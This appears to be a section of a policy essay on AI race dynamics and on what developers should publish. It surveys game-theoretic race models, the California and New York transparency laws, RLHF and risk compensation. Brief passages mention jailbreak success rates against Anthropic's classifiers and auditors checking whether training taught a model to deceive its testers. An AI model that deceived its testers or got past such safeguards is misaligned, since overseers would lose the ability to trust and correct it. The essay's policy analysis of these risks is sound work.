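Bostrom thinks openness about a project's values, goals and governance could build trust and reduce the pressure to compromise on safety. Publishing methods might also be evidence of good intentions if the publisher gave up a lot by doing so. A leader that gave away its best methods would show that it was willing to let rivals catch up. DeepSeek's openness is weaker evidence, because a follower has less to lose. According to the leaked transcript, openness also costs the company little revenue, since DeepSeek's prices are so low that nobody else can make money hosting its models.

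## The case for disclosing capabilities and safety work but not methods

People who take the middle position think developers should disclose their capabilities and safety work but keep their training methods to themselves. Much of what supporters of publication want does not require publishing methods. A company can tell the public what its system can do, and which safety tests it failed, without explaining how to build another. Outsiders can criticise a safety plan without knowing how the training data was prepared. People who hold this position therefore think the dispute largely disappears once each kind of openness is considered separately.

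This compromise won't satisfy those who want powerful AI in many hands, as Altman did in 2015 and LeCun did in 2026, because a published test result doesn't give anyone a model. It offers more to people who mainly want public oversight or want rivals to be less frightened, provided that developers can disclose capabilities and safety work without revealing their methods.

### Bostrom's answer for each kind

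Bostrom took roughly this position in 2017. He added that the case for openness can differ between kinds of information only to the extent that a developer can share one kind without revealing much about another.

On that condition, he favoured openness about safety techniques, including what developers know about the risks. He also favoured openness about goals and governance, which should help projects whose goals appeal to many people. Publishing algorithms and code is risky, especially late in a race, when the leader most needs to be able to slow down.

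Capabilities are the difficult case. People who know what AI can do and what its developers expect next can plan for it, and can fund more safety research if the risks look serious. They don't need technical detail to do either. But rivals can use the same information to judge how close they are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled this problem and concluded that revealing capabilities helps unless the race is highly decisive, meaning a small advantage nearly settles who wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

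Bostrom also noted that a government that can see a company's capabilities knows when to step in and take control. Publishing methods makes a government takeover less likely, because developers in many countries then have them and there is less to seize. Disclosing capabilities but not methods, as developers would under the middle position, therefore seems the combination most likely to lead to nationalisation. Bostrom was unsure whether nationalisation would be good or bad, since that depends partly on who would otherwise control advanced AI.

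### What California and New York require

American state laws make much the same distinction. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. With each new model, these developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

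The list includes no training methods, and a developer need not describe its model's architecture, data or algorithms. It may also redact published material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years.

For models that a company uses only in-house, the law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

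New York's RAISE Act is very similar to California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats most of California's wording on frameworks, reports and redactions, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California allows 15 days. Illinois has a broadly similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

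These laws face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. In November 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed California's laws among the targets of the Justice Department's AI litigation task force.

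A developer can also comply with SB 53 without disclosing much. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend the general design, in which companies choose their own practices and the state checks their claims. They say California still needs a stronger system for checking and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

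The computing threshold may also be a problem, because algorithmic progress could let a company with very good secret methods build a dangerous model that falls below it. The legislature seems to have anticipated something like this, since California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027.

### When a safety technique is also a training method

The laws treat safety work and training methods as separate, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard counterexample, is both. People compare pairs of answers from a model. A second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

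Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 as a contribution to safety. It's hard to write down exactly what an AI system should do, and a badly written goal can be dangerous, so they wanted the system to learn the goal from people's judgments. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

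RLHF turned out to be very useful commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained partly with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, launched that November, used the same approach. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI later found that RLHF barely changed the model's average score on multiple-choice exam questions, from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent. So RLHF added little to what the model knew, but made it far more pleasant to use and easier to sell. A closely related technique, in which a program that checks answers replaces the human judges, does improve capabilities. The K2 Team used much the same kind of training for scientific reasoning.

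Publishing RLHF helped other developers build competing products. But Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 RLHF paper, argued in 2023 that it had probably had little effect on the pace of AI, because simply training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. If he is right, keeping RLHF secret would have delayed competitors only briefly, and safety researchers would have lost a tool they could study and improve.

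Safety work was easier to separate from training methods in a 2025 case. Anthropic published a safeguard called constitutional classifiers, which are additional models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers for help with things like chemical weapons. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of attempts that got past the model's defences from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these classifiers in place, saying it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to need them.

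A rival that copied the classifiers would learn almost nothing about training a stronger model, but it might feel able to release a strong model it had been holding back. RLHF affects a race differently because it gave followers part of a training method.

Developers could decide what to publish based on how much it reveals about building the model. Test results, incident reports and filters that sit outside the model reveal relatively little. Safety techniques that change training are much harder to share safely, but they may matter most, since a filter doesn't change what the model would do without it.

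### Why safer technology can encourage haste

Risk compensation is economists' term for people's tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster. A developer in a race has an added reason to take more risks, because if it doesn't use a safety improvement to move faster, it may fall behind a rival that does.

Suppose a developer values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 20 and a disaster at 0. It can build a cautious system, with a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 2 per cent risk of disaster, or a fast one, with a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 16 per cent risk of disaster. The cautious system has an expected value of 58.8 (0.98 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20)) and the fast one has an expected value of 57.1 (0.84 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20)), so the developer chooses the cautious system.

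Then someone publishes a technique that halves both risks. Caution is now worth 59.4 and speed is worth 62.6, so the developer switches to the fast system, and the risk of disaster rises from 2 per cent to 8 per cent. A technique that cut both risks by only a tenth would have left the developer cautious and everyone slightly safer. An improvement large enough to make the developer switch leaves everyone safer only if it cuts the risks more than eightfold.

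A developer hostile enough to consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster would have chosen the fast system from the start. For this developer, the technique cuts the risk from 16 per cent to 8 per cent, and there is no faster system to switch to.

*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, an August 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe, studies this problem. Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager to turn the paper's model into a web app, explains the main result, which is that competition can wipe out the whole safety gain from a breakthrough. Companies can use the breakthrough to build safer systems that are as capable as before, but competition can push them to build more capable systems at the old level of risk instead.

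The group also finds that safety improvements always reduce risk when companies are already at a "performance boundary", where further performance gains would be prohibitively expensive, as they were for the hostile developer. Away from that boundary, only the largest improvements are certain to help. Oddly, this means that a small safety discovery may do the most good among developers who care least about safety, because they are already pushing performance as far as they can.

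Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a similar result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft about races between countries. In their model, safety improvements can increase total risk until the technology is safe enough, after which they reduce it. That point comes sooner when enmity is high. But enmity is never good for safety, because it is why countries cut corners.

Stafford and colleagues treat the worst case, an increase in total risk, as a main result. But Modeling Cooperation says that in the model by Trager and his co-authors, this outcome is very unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions about how the improvement works and what determines who wins the race. Partial compensation seems much more plausible. AI developers keep finding ways to build more capable systems, so they probably don't stay at a performance boundary for long. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges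 that its version leaves out the possibility that safety discoveries encourage research that moves the boundary.

A new safeguard gives a developer a reason to go on, but some safety work may avoid this problem. A comment on the forum post *notes on risk compensation* points out that developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and that the one who expects the least danger is likely to press ahead. Shared tests and other evidence about risk can bring their estimates closer together. If a test shows that a system is more dangerous than its developer believed, the developer has a reason to slow down.

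Bostrom is probably still right that sharing safety techniques is better than hiding them, since one careless developer can endanger everyone and can't use a technique it doesn't know about. But the benefit is likely to be smaller than laboratory results suggest, because those results don't account for changes in the developer's behaviour.

### Showing methods to a few people

Developers can keep their training details unpublished and still show them in confidence to regulators or auditors, who won't build a competing model. This would help when nobody can check a safety claim without those details. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether training taught a model to deceive its testers has to see what the training rewarded.

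Neither state requires this yet. The California office receives summaries that the companies write themselves. Moses argues that such internal reports consistently underestimate threats. Another Californian law, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved auditors, but developers don't have to hire them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to prepare recommendations by mid-November on compulsory independent checks and embedded auditors.

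In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also wants to go further than disclosure. He says transparency was the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that this period is over. He proposes compulsory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wants to give the government the power to block a dangerous model.

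Developers or countries could also share selectively with each other. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can sometimes hold without an enforcer because both sides do better by keeping it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest giving safety knowledge to the leader in races where the loser could also cause a disaster. In their model, developers in such a race take less care overall, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

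Confidential disclosure lacks several advantages of publication. It does little to reassure rivals, who can't read a report held by a Californian government office and may not believe an official who vouches for it. It also leaves criticism to a few people instead of a large and varied group. When METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence in October 2026, readers of the redacted report had to rely on METR's judgment about the parts they couldn't see.

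Bostrom describes technocrats who would rather inform selected experts than the public, because they fear that a wide debate would be heated and unhelpful. Opponents object on democratic grounds that the decisions are too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and government insiders, who may look after their own interests.

The experts also change jobs. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another now works at the California office that receives the confidential summaries. An auditor who studied several companies' training methods and then joined one of them would find it hard to forget the others' methods.

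## How a shorter lead lowers safety in the basic race model

The earlier arithmetic about leads assumed that the follower would skip its safety work. Whether it does so depends on how much it wants to win and how much danger it will accept. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this choice, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI.

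### A race decided by capability minus safety

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

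A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level slightly below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *D* to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore holds back as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants the most safety it can have without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

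For example, let *D* be 0.4 and *e* be 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1 to overtake, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5), so the follower has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.2. That is better than the 0.12 it would get by losing, so it would take the risk. Both teams would prefer the leader to win at 0.6, but the leader has to stay at 0.5 to keep the follower from overtaking.

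### When publication also lowers enmity

Suppose the leader publishes its methods and its lead halves to 0.2. Its safety level falls to 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

Supporters of publication would reply that openness also lowers enmity. If publication halves enmity too, from 0.8 to 0.4, safety returns to 0.5 (0.2/0.4). If enmity falls by only a quarter, to 0.6, safety is 0.33. In this model, publication reduces safety when it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than enmity, unless the remaining lead is still enough for complete safety. A developer with a lead of 0.9 and enmity of 0.4, for example, could lose half its lead and still take every precaution.

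Armstrong and colleagues name sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity, but they don't model how sharing affects the lead. The fall in enmity also seems hard to measure. Google's published research did little to reassure Altman in 2015, which suggests the fall may be small.

Developers can also lower enmity without publishing their methods. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give away part of its enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and every firm values the gifts as highly as its own profits, effective enmity halves. In the example, a leader that lowered enmity to 0.4 this way would keep its whole lead of 0.4 and could choose complete safety. The pledge works only if the firms believe that the winner will honour it.

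### More teams and smaller differences

Publication can bring in new competitors and help existing ones, and both effects tend to reduce the lead. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best and the next is *µ*/(*n* + 1), where *µ* is the range of capabilities. The gap is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five.

Armstrong and colleagues averaged the risk over all possible gaps. When *µ* is no larger than *e*, the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). When *µ* is larger, they add (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ), because a leader that has already reached complete safety gains nothing from a longer lead. Their formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

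| Range of capabilities (*µ*) | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 92% | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |
| 2 | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

When the range of ability is narrow, a team can make up for almost any shortfall by taking risks, whereas when it is wide, ability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by neglecting safety. Publication would narrow the range if it brought weaker teams closer to the best. With two teams and *e* = 1, narrowing the range from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 67 to 83 per cent, the same increase as from adding three teams. Doing both raises it to 92 per cent.

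The risk depends on *µ* and *e* only through their ratio, so halving both the range and enmity leaves the risk unchanged.

More teams always mean more risk when capabilities are public. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can sometimes lower the risk by making a weak team, which would take the most risks, less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues think the best way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage mergers. A merger pools knowledge, as publication does, but leaves fewer competitors. They also found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own, though later models qualify their findings about how information affects safety.

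### A lead that shrinks every month

Armstrong and colleagues treat the lead as fixed, but a leader's methods spread during the race. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion of the leader's methods, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If diffusion closes 5 per cent a month and the two developers' own research is equally fast, about 55 per cent of the lead is left after a year. At the rate of 10.6 per cent in Gan's main scenario, 28 per cent is left.

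A leader with faster research keeps part of its lead indefinitely. Suppose its research adds 0.04 to its capability each month, while the follower's own research adds 0.02. If diffusion closes 5 per cent of the gap a month, the gap settles at 0.4, where the leader's extra 0.02 offsets diffusion. If publication doubles the rate of diffusion, the gap settles at 0.2. These leads gave safety levels of 0.5 and 0.25 in the earlier example, where enmity was 0.8. The two models measure capability on different scales, so combining them is only an illustration. But it suggests that a leader can't recover its old lead just by making discoveries at the same rate as before.

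A leader that pauses loses its lead faster, because the follower's own research now closes the gap as well. With a gap of 0.4 and diffusion at 5 per cent, a tenth of the lead is left after a year, and the follower catches up after 14 months. With a gap of 0.2 and diffusion at 10 per cent, the follower catches up after seven months.

These pauses are longer than the leads, which are ten and five months at the speed the two developers were moving before the pause. The follower slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped, because it has less left to copy. A nine-month lead might therefore allow more than nine months of safety work, which is more than the earlier subtraction suggests.

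Gan's main scenario has a lead of six months and a pause of up to 12 months, both taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model matches these figures only if diffusion provides 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. This share follows from the assumptions, so it doesn't show how much real followers copy. If the share is that high, blocking diffusion would lengthen the possible pause considerably, though publication is only one way methods spread.

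How quickly a follower catches up also depends on its computing power. In the same scenario, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Secrecy would slow this rival less, because the rival relies more on its own research.

### The jump at the finish

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the difference. A team just behind can therefore go from certain defeat to certain victory by cutting safety slightly. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018) traces the race to the bottom to this "cliff". The cut adds very little danger and gains the team a lot, so it is worth making even for a team that would much rather see its rival build a safe AI than have anyone build an unsafe one.

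Real races involve luck, and a developer that is slightly behind might still win. For races where the odds change smoothly, the post derives a rule about shifting a small amount of resources from safety to speed. The shift lowers the developer's chance of building a safe system by some percentage and raises its chance of winning by another. It benefits the developer only if the first percentage divided by the second is less than the proportion of value the developer expects to lose if its rival wins.

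For two equally safe developers with enmity of 0.8, that proportion is 0.8. Cutting safety by 1 per cent to raise the chance of winning by 2 per cent is worthwhile, because the ratio of the two is 0.5, which is less than 0.8. If the same cut raises the chance of winning by only 1 per cent, the ratio is 1 and the cut isn't worthwhile. At a cliff the ratio is close to zero, so the cut is almost always worthwhile. The incentive also depends on who is catching up. If the rival is twice as safe as the developer, the proportion falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the developer has less reason to hurry.

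Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and a race is most decisive when the highest score always wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, another paper by Gan, illustrates this with numbers. In its main scenario, a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize. The three labs hurry through the last stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Making the contest half as decisive lowers that probability to 49 per cent, and making it twice as decisive raises it to 81 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

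The warning about extra competitors also holds without the cliff. In the same scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four.

The warning about small leads also partly holds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The winner is uncertain, and a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. When the countries are nearly level, both still race unless they think a catastrophe would be bad enough. More uncertainty about who would win makes a pause easier to sustain. However, the exact formula *D*/*e* depends on the cliff, as does its prediction that tied teams take no precautions.

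Gan's paper on labs also describes a case in which publication removes the pressure to race. If every lab immediately publishes all its findings about capabilities, no lab can get ahead, because each discovery helps them all equally. Each lab also takes full account of the danger its research adds. The labs therefore slow to the pace they would have chosen under a common rule. In the main scenario, they take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent.

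Armstrong and colleagues would predict the opposite, because equal capabilities mean no lead and therefore no safety. The predictions differ because Armstrong's teams can win by skipping precautions when their capabilities are equal, whereas Gan's labs all do a fixed amount of safety work and choose only how much computing power to use for research. If one of Gan's labs could launch the shared system first by cutting its tests short, the labs would race again.

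Gan also notes that publication in practice falls short of this ideal. Delays give the publisher a head start, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish. A leader that published its findings while its rivals kept theirs secret would give up part of its lead without ending the race.

### Choosing only once

In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, point out this limitation and study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the firms are in danger whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm that slows down can speed up again if its rival doesn't slow down too, so each has a reason not to start a race.

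If the danger from racing is low enough, the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown (pacing). At a moderate level of danger, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If the danger is high, they can sustain pacing, and it is no longer stable for both to always race.

A short lead doesn't have to mean less safety when both firms fear a disaster enough and can see each other's progress soon enough to respond. In the pacing outcome, the leader may stop and let its rival catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety knowledge does. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader races on instead.

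Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion is more likely to hold when developers think the danger is small. It may also describe the final stage of a race well. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms compete indefinitely, so each can always punish the other later. But a rival's threat to race afterwards would not deter a developer that could win permanently.

Repeated choices can also make a race worse. A comment on the 2018 forum post suggests modelling AI development as hundreds of rounds. Developers would earn money and power in each round according to how much they had invested in capabilities. A developer that needs revenue to pay for its next model would then have a reason to hurry long before the finish, even without a cliff.

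### When developers can buy both safety and speed

In the basic model, every increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. In practice, some safety work lowers it by less, or even improves the product, as RLHF did. A developer with more resources can also spend more on both safety and speed.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed, so extra competitors raise the risk in this model too. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With only a few, extra resources may make AI safer because the firms can do more safety work alongside their capabilities work, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over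 safety*. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk instead.

A published method that saves each firm research costs is a little like extra resources, so it might make a small industry safer if no new firms entered. But publication also makes entry easier, which could raise the number of firms above the critical number. Beyond that point, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway.

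### Danger from the losers

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the equilibrium they work out, the follower stays just behind the leader, ready to overtake. With *D* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.8, the follower's safety level is only about 0.1. This does no harm if the follower never finishes its AI. If it does finish, and the two systems matter equally, average safety is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the leader alone. If publication halves the lead, the average falls to 0.15, so safety still halves, but from a lower starting point. The developers might also take less care, as they do in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

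A lead gives much less protection if the follower's system remains dangerous after the leader has finished. In Gan's two-country scenario, a 24-month joint pause lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country completes the last stage. If the follower's system stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the probability is 79 per cent.

If each developer's system can cause a catastrophe, adding developers is itself dangerous. In Gan's paper on labs, when the danger from each lab's system is held fixed, the labs may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case from one lab to five.

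A long lead may not always make a race safer. In Stafford and colleagues' model of races between countries, moderately hostile followers use a risky technology only if they catch up with the leader. But when enmity is high, a wider gap can make a disaster more likely, so helping a very hostile follower catch up could reduce the risk.

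## What happens when rivals can see each other's progress

Supporters of publication argue that it reduces fear, because a developer that can see how far its rivals have got doesn't have to assume the worst. Economists and political scientists have tested part of this argument with mathematical models. In these models, developers may learn how capable a rival is, whether it has stopped, or whether it has found a danger, but they never receive its methods. The results therefore support publishing methods only to the extent that methods reveal progress, and developers can usually reveal progress in other ways, such as publishing test results.

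Having a rival's methods is more useful than knowing its score. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a study of how advances cluster in science and technology, predicts that people who can see the best existing solution will make small improvements to it. Those who can't see it have to refine a weaker solution of their own or attempt a larger advance to surpass the best one.

Publishing methods can reveal the gap between developers and also change it. Suppose a leader is nine months ahead, but the follower believes the gap is only three months and is skipping safety tests to catch up. If the leader publishes good test results, the follower could learn that it is much further behind than it thought, and it might stop trying to catch up. If the leader instead publishes its methods, and they save the follower six months of research, the gap will shrink to the three months the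 follower had assumed.

### Three levels of knowledge

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two countries racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. As in the basic race model, each country's score is its capability minus its safety level, but the country with the higher score is no longer certain to win. If the countries score *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* is decisiveness.

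When *m* is 0, each country has an equal chance of winning whatever it does. As *m* grows, the outcome depends less on luck. If two countries are tied and one cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent when *m* is 2, to 65 per cent when *m* is 6, and to 88 per cent when *m* is 20.

The model has three versions, which differ only in what the countries know. In the unknown case, neither country knows any capability, including its own, so both choose the same safety level. In the private case, each knows only its own. A strong country expects to win, so it can be careful, while a weak one takes more risks to compensate. In the public case, each country knows both capabilities and chooses its safety level based on the gap between them.

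The unknown case is never more dangerous than the private one, because a country that doesn't know whether it is weak can't tell whether taking risks would help it. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't think this degree of ignorance is realistic, since countries usually have some idea of how to build a new technology. They consider the private case more realistic because real races often involve closely guarded secrets.

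When countries that knew only their own progress can also see their rivals', the effect depends on how close they are. If one is far ahead, they compete less, because the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader has room to be careful. If they are close, they cut safety sharply, because a small advantage could win the race.

### How luck changes the effect

Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness. When the higher score always wins, a race with private knowledge is most dangerous if both countries are weak, since a strong country would have won with a higher safety level. A race with public knowledge is most dangerous if the two countries are close in capability, however strong they are. Two countries are much more often close than both weak. If capabilities are random, they have a 19 per cent chance of being within a tenth of the range of each other, but a 1 per cent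 chance of both being in the bottom tenth.

When luck matters more to who wins, close races with public knowledge become safer fairly quickly, because a small cut in safety no longer gains much and both countries become more careful. With private knowledge, much of the danger comes from weak countries, which change their behaviour more slowly. Public knowledge is therefore safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below some level, which is about 6 in the main example, where the range of capabilities (*µ*) is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9.

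Armstrong and colleagues found that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, but they assumed that the team with the best score always wins. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the working-paper version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' study, concludes that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high.

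Even then, it isn't always more dangerous. When the higher score always wins, a country that knows nothing chooses a safety level of *µ*/(2*e*), where *e* is enmity. A country that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(1 + *e*), and a leader that can see its lead *D* chooses *D*/*e*. In each case the maximum is 1. These rules give the following probabilities of disaster for two countries:

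| Range of capabilities (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Public knowledge of each developer's progress raises the risk when the range of capabilities is wide, but lowers it when the range is 1 and enmity is 0.5. If the follower doesn't much mind losing, the leader can be careful even when its lead is small. A leader that can't see the gap has to allow for a stronger rival than it really has. Seeing each other's progress is therefore more likely to help rivals on fairly good terms.

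Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. On that view, developers scaling up a known design are in a more decisive race than developers looking for a new one, and have more to fear from learning that they are level with their rivals.

### Missiles, satellites and secret bombs

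Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with four historical cases, which fit the model unevenly.

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". If the United States had believed it was hopelessly behind, it might have given up the race. But the Soviet Union offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The Americans hurried to build their own. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

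Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing what it could do. The case does show that an unsupported claim can frighten a rival without discouraging it. But the United States kept building missiles even after it learned that it was well ahead, and had built more than 1,000 by 1965. The case is also partly about the number of missiles each side built, whereas the model is about developing a new technology.

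The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, is a better example of rivals finding out that they are close. The United States had known about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority. After Sputnik he reversed that decision, and the country launched its first satellite four months later. This is good evidence that visible progress can make a rival hurry, but weaker evidence that the rival will neglect safety, since a country can also hurry by spending more money.

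South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret, and it assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without prompting rivals to build their own. In the fourth case, countries such as Argentina and Brazil could build nuclear weapons but have not tried to catch up with powers whose arsenals are public knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the gap. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers countries peaceful nuclear technology, and a country that began a weapons programme would risk retaliation, so it is hard to know how much the visible gap contributed.

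### Seeing a rival stop

Like Armstrong's teams, the countries in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does next. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can respond. Both improve their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. As long as either is still developing, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

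If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where the risk of losing all its profits exceeds the percentage gain from further progress, even if its rival stood still. Suppose another month of development would add 3 per cent to a firm's profits, while the monthly risk of disaster starts at 1 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points each month. The risk reaches 3 per cent after 20 months, so the firms will stop by then.

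The reason is that a firm left alone at that point would choose to stop. Each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, so it loses nothing by stopping first. The firms might still have done better by agreeing to stop earlier, since part of what each gains by continuing comes at the other's expense.

A firm that stops first is at a disadvantage if its rival is slow to notice. Until the rival notices, it keeps improving its technology and taking business from the firm that has stopped, and the disaster can still happen. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria (sets of strategies from which no firm gains by departing alone) in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, so a long delay makes an endless race possible but not inevitable.

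When firms learn of each other's decisions quickly enough, and profits and risks meet some further conditions, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each would still rather stop second, so they may go past the definite point. The average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay in learning of a rival's decision. A firm that outlasts its rival gains only what it can earn before the rival's decision becomes known, which is too little to justify staying in a dangerous race for long.

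How quickly firms must learn that a rival has stopped, in order to rule out an endless race, depends on the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, if firms never stopped racing, disaster would come after one unit of time on average. If that unit is a year, an endless race is an equilibrium only when a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. Developers would surely learn sooner than that, so firms that are sure of each other don't need fast news when the danger is this severe.

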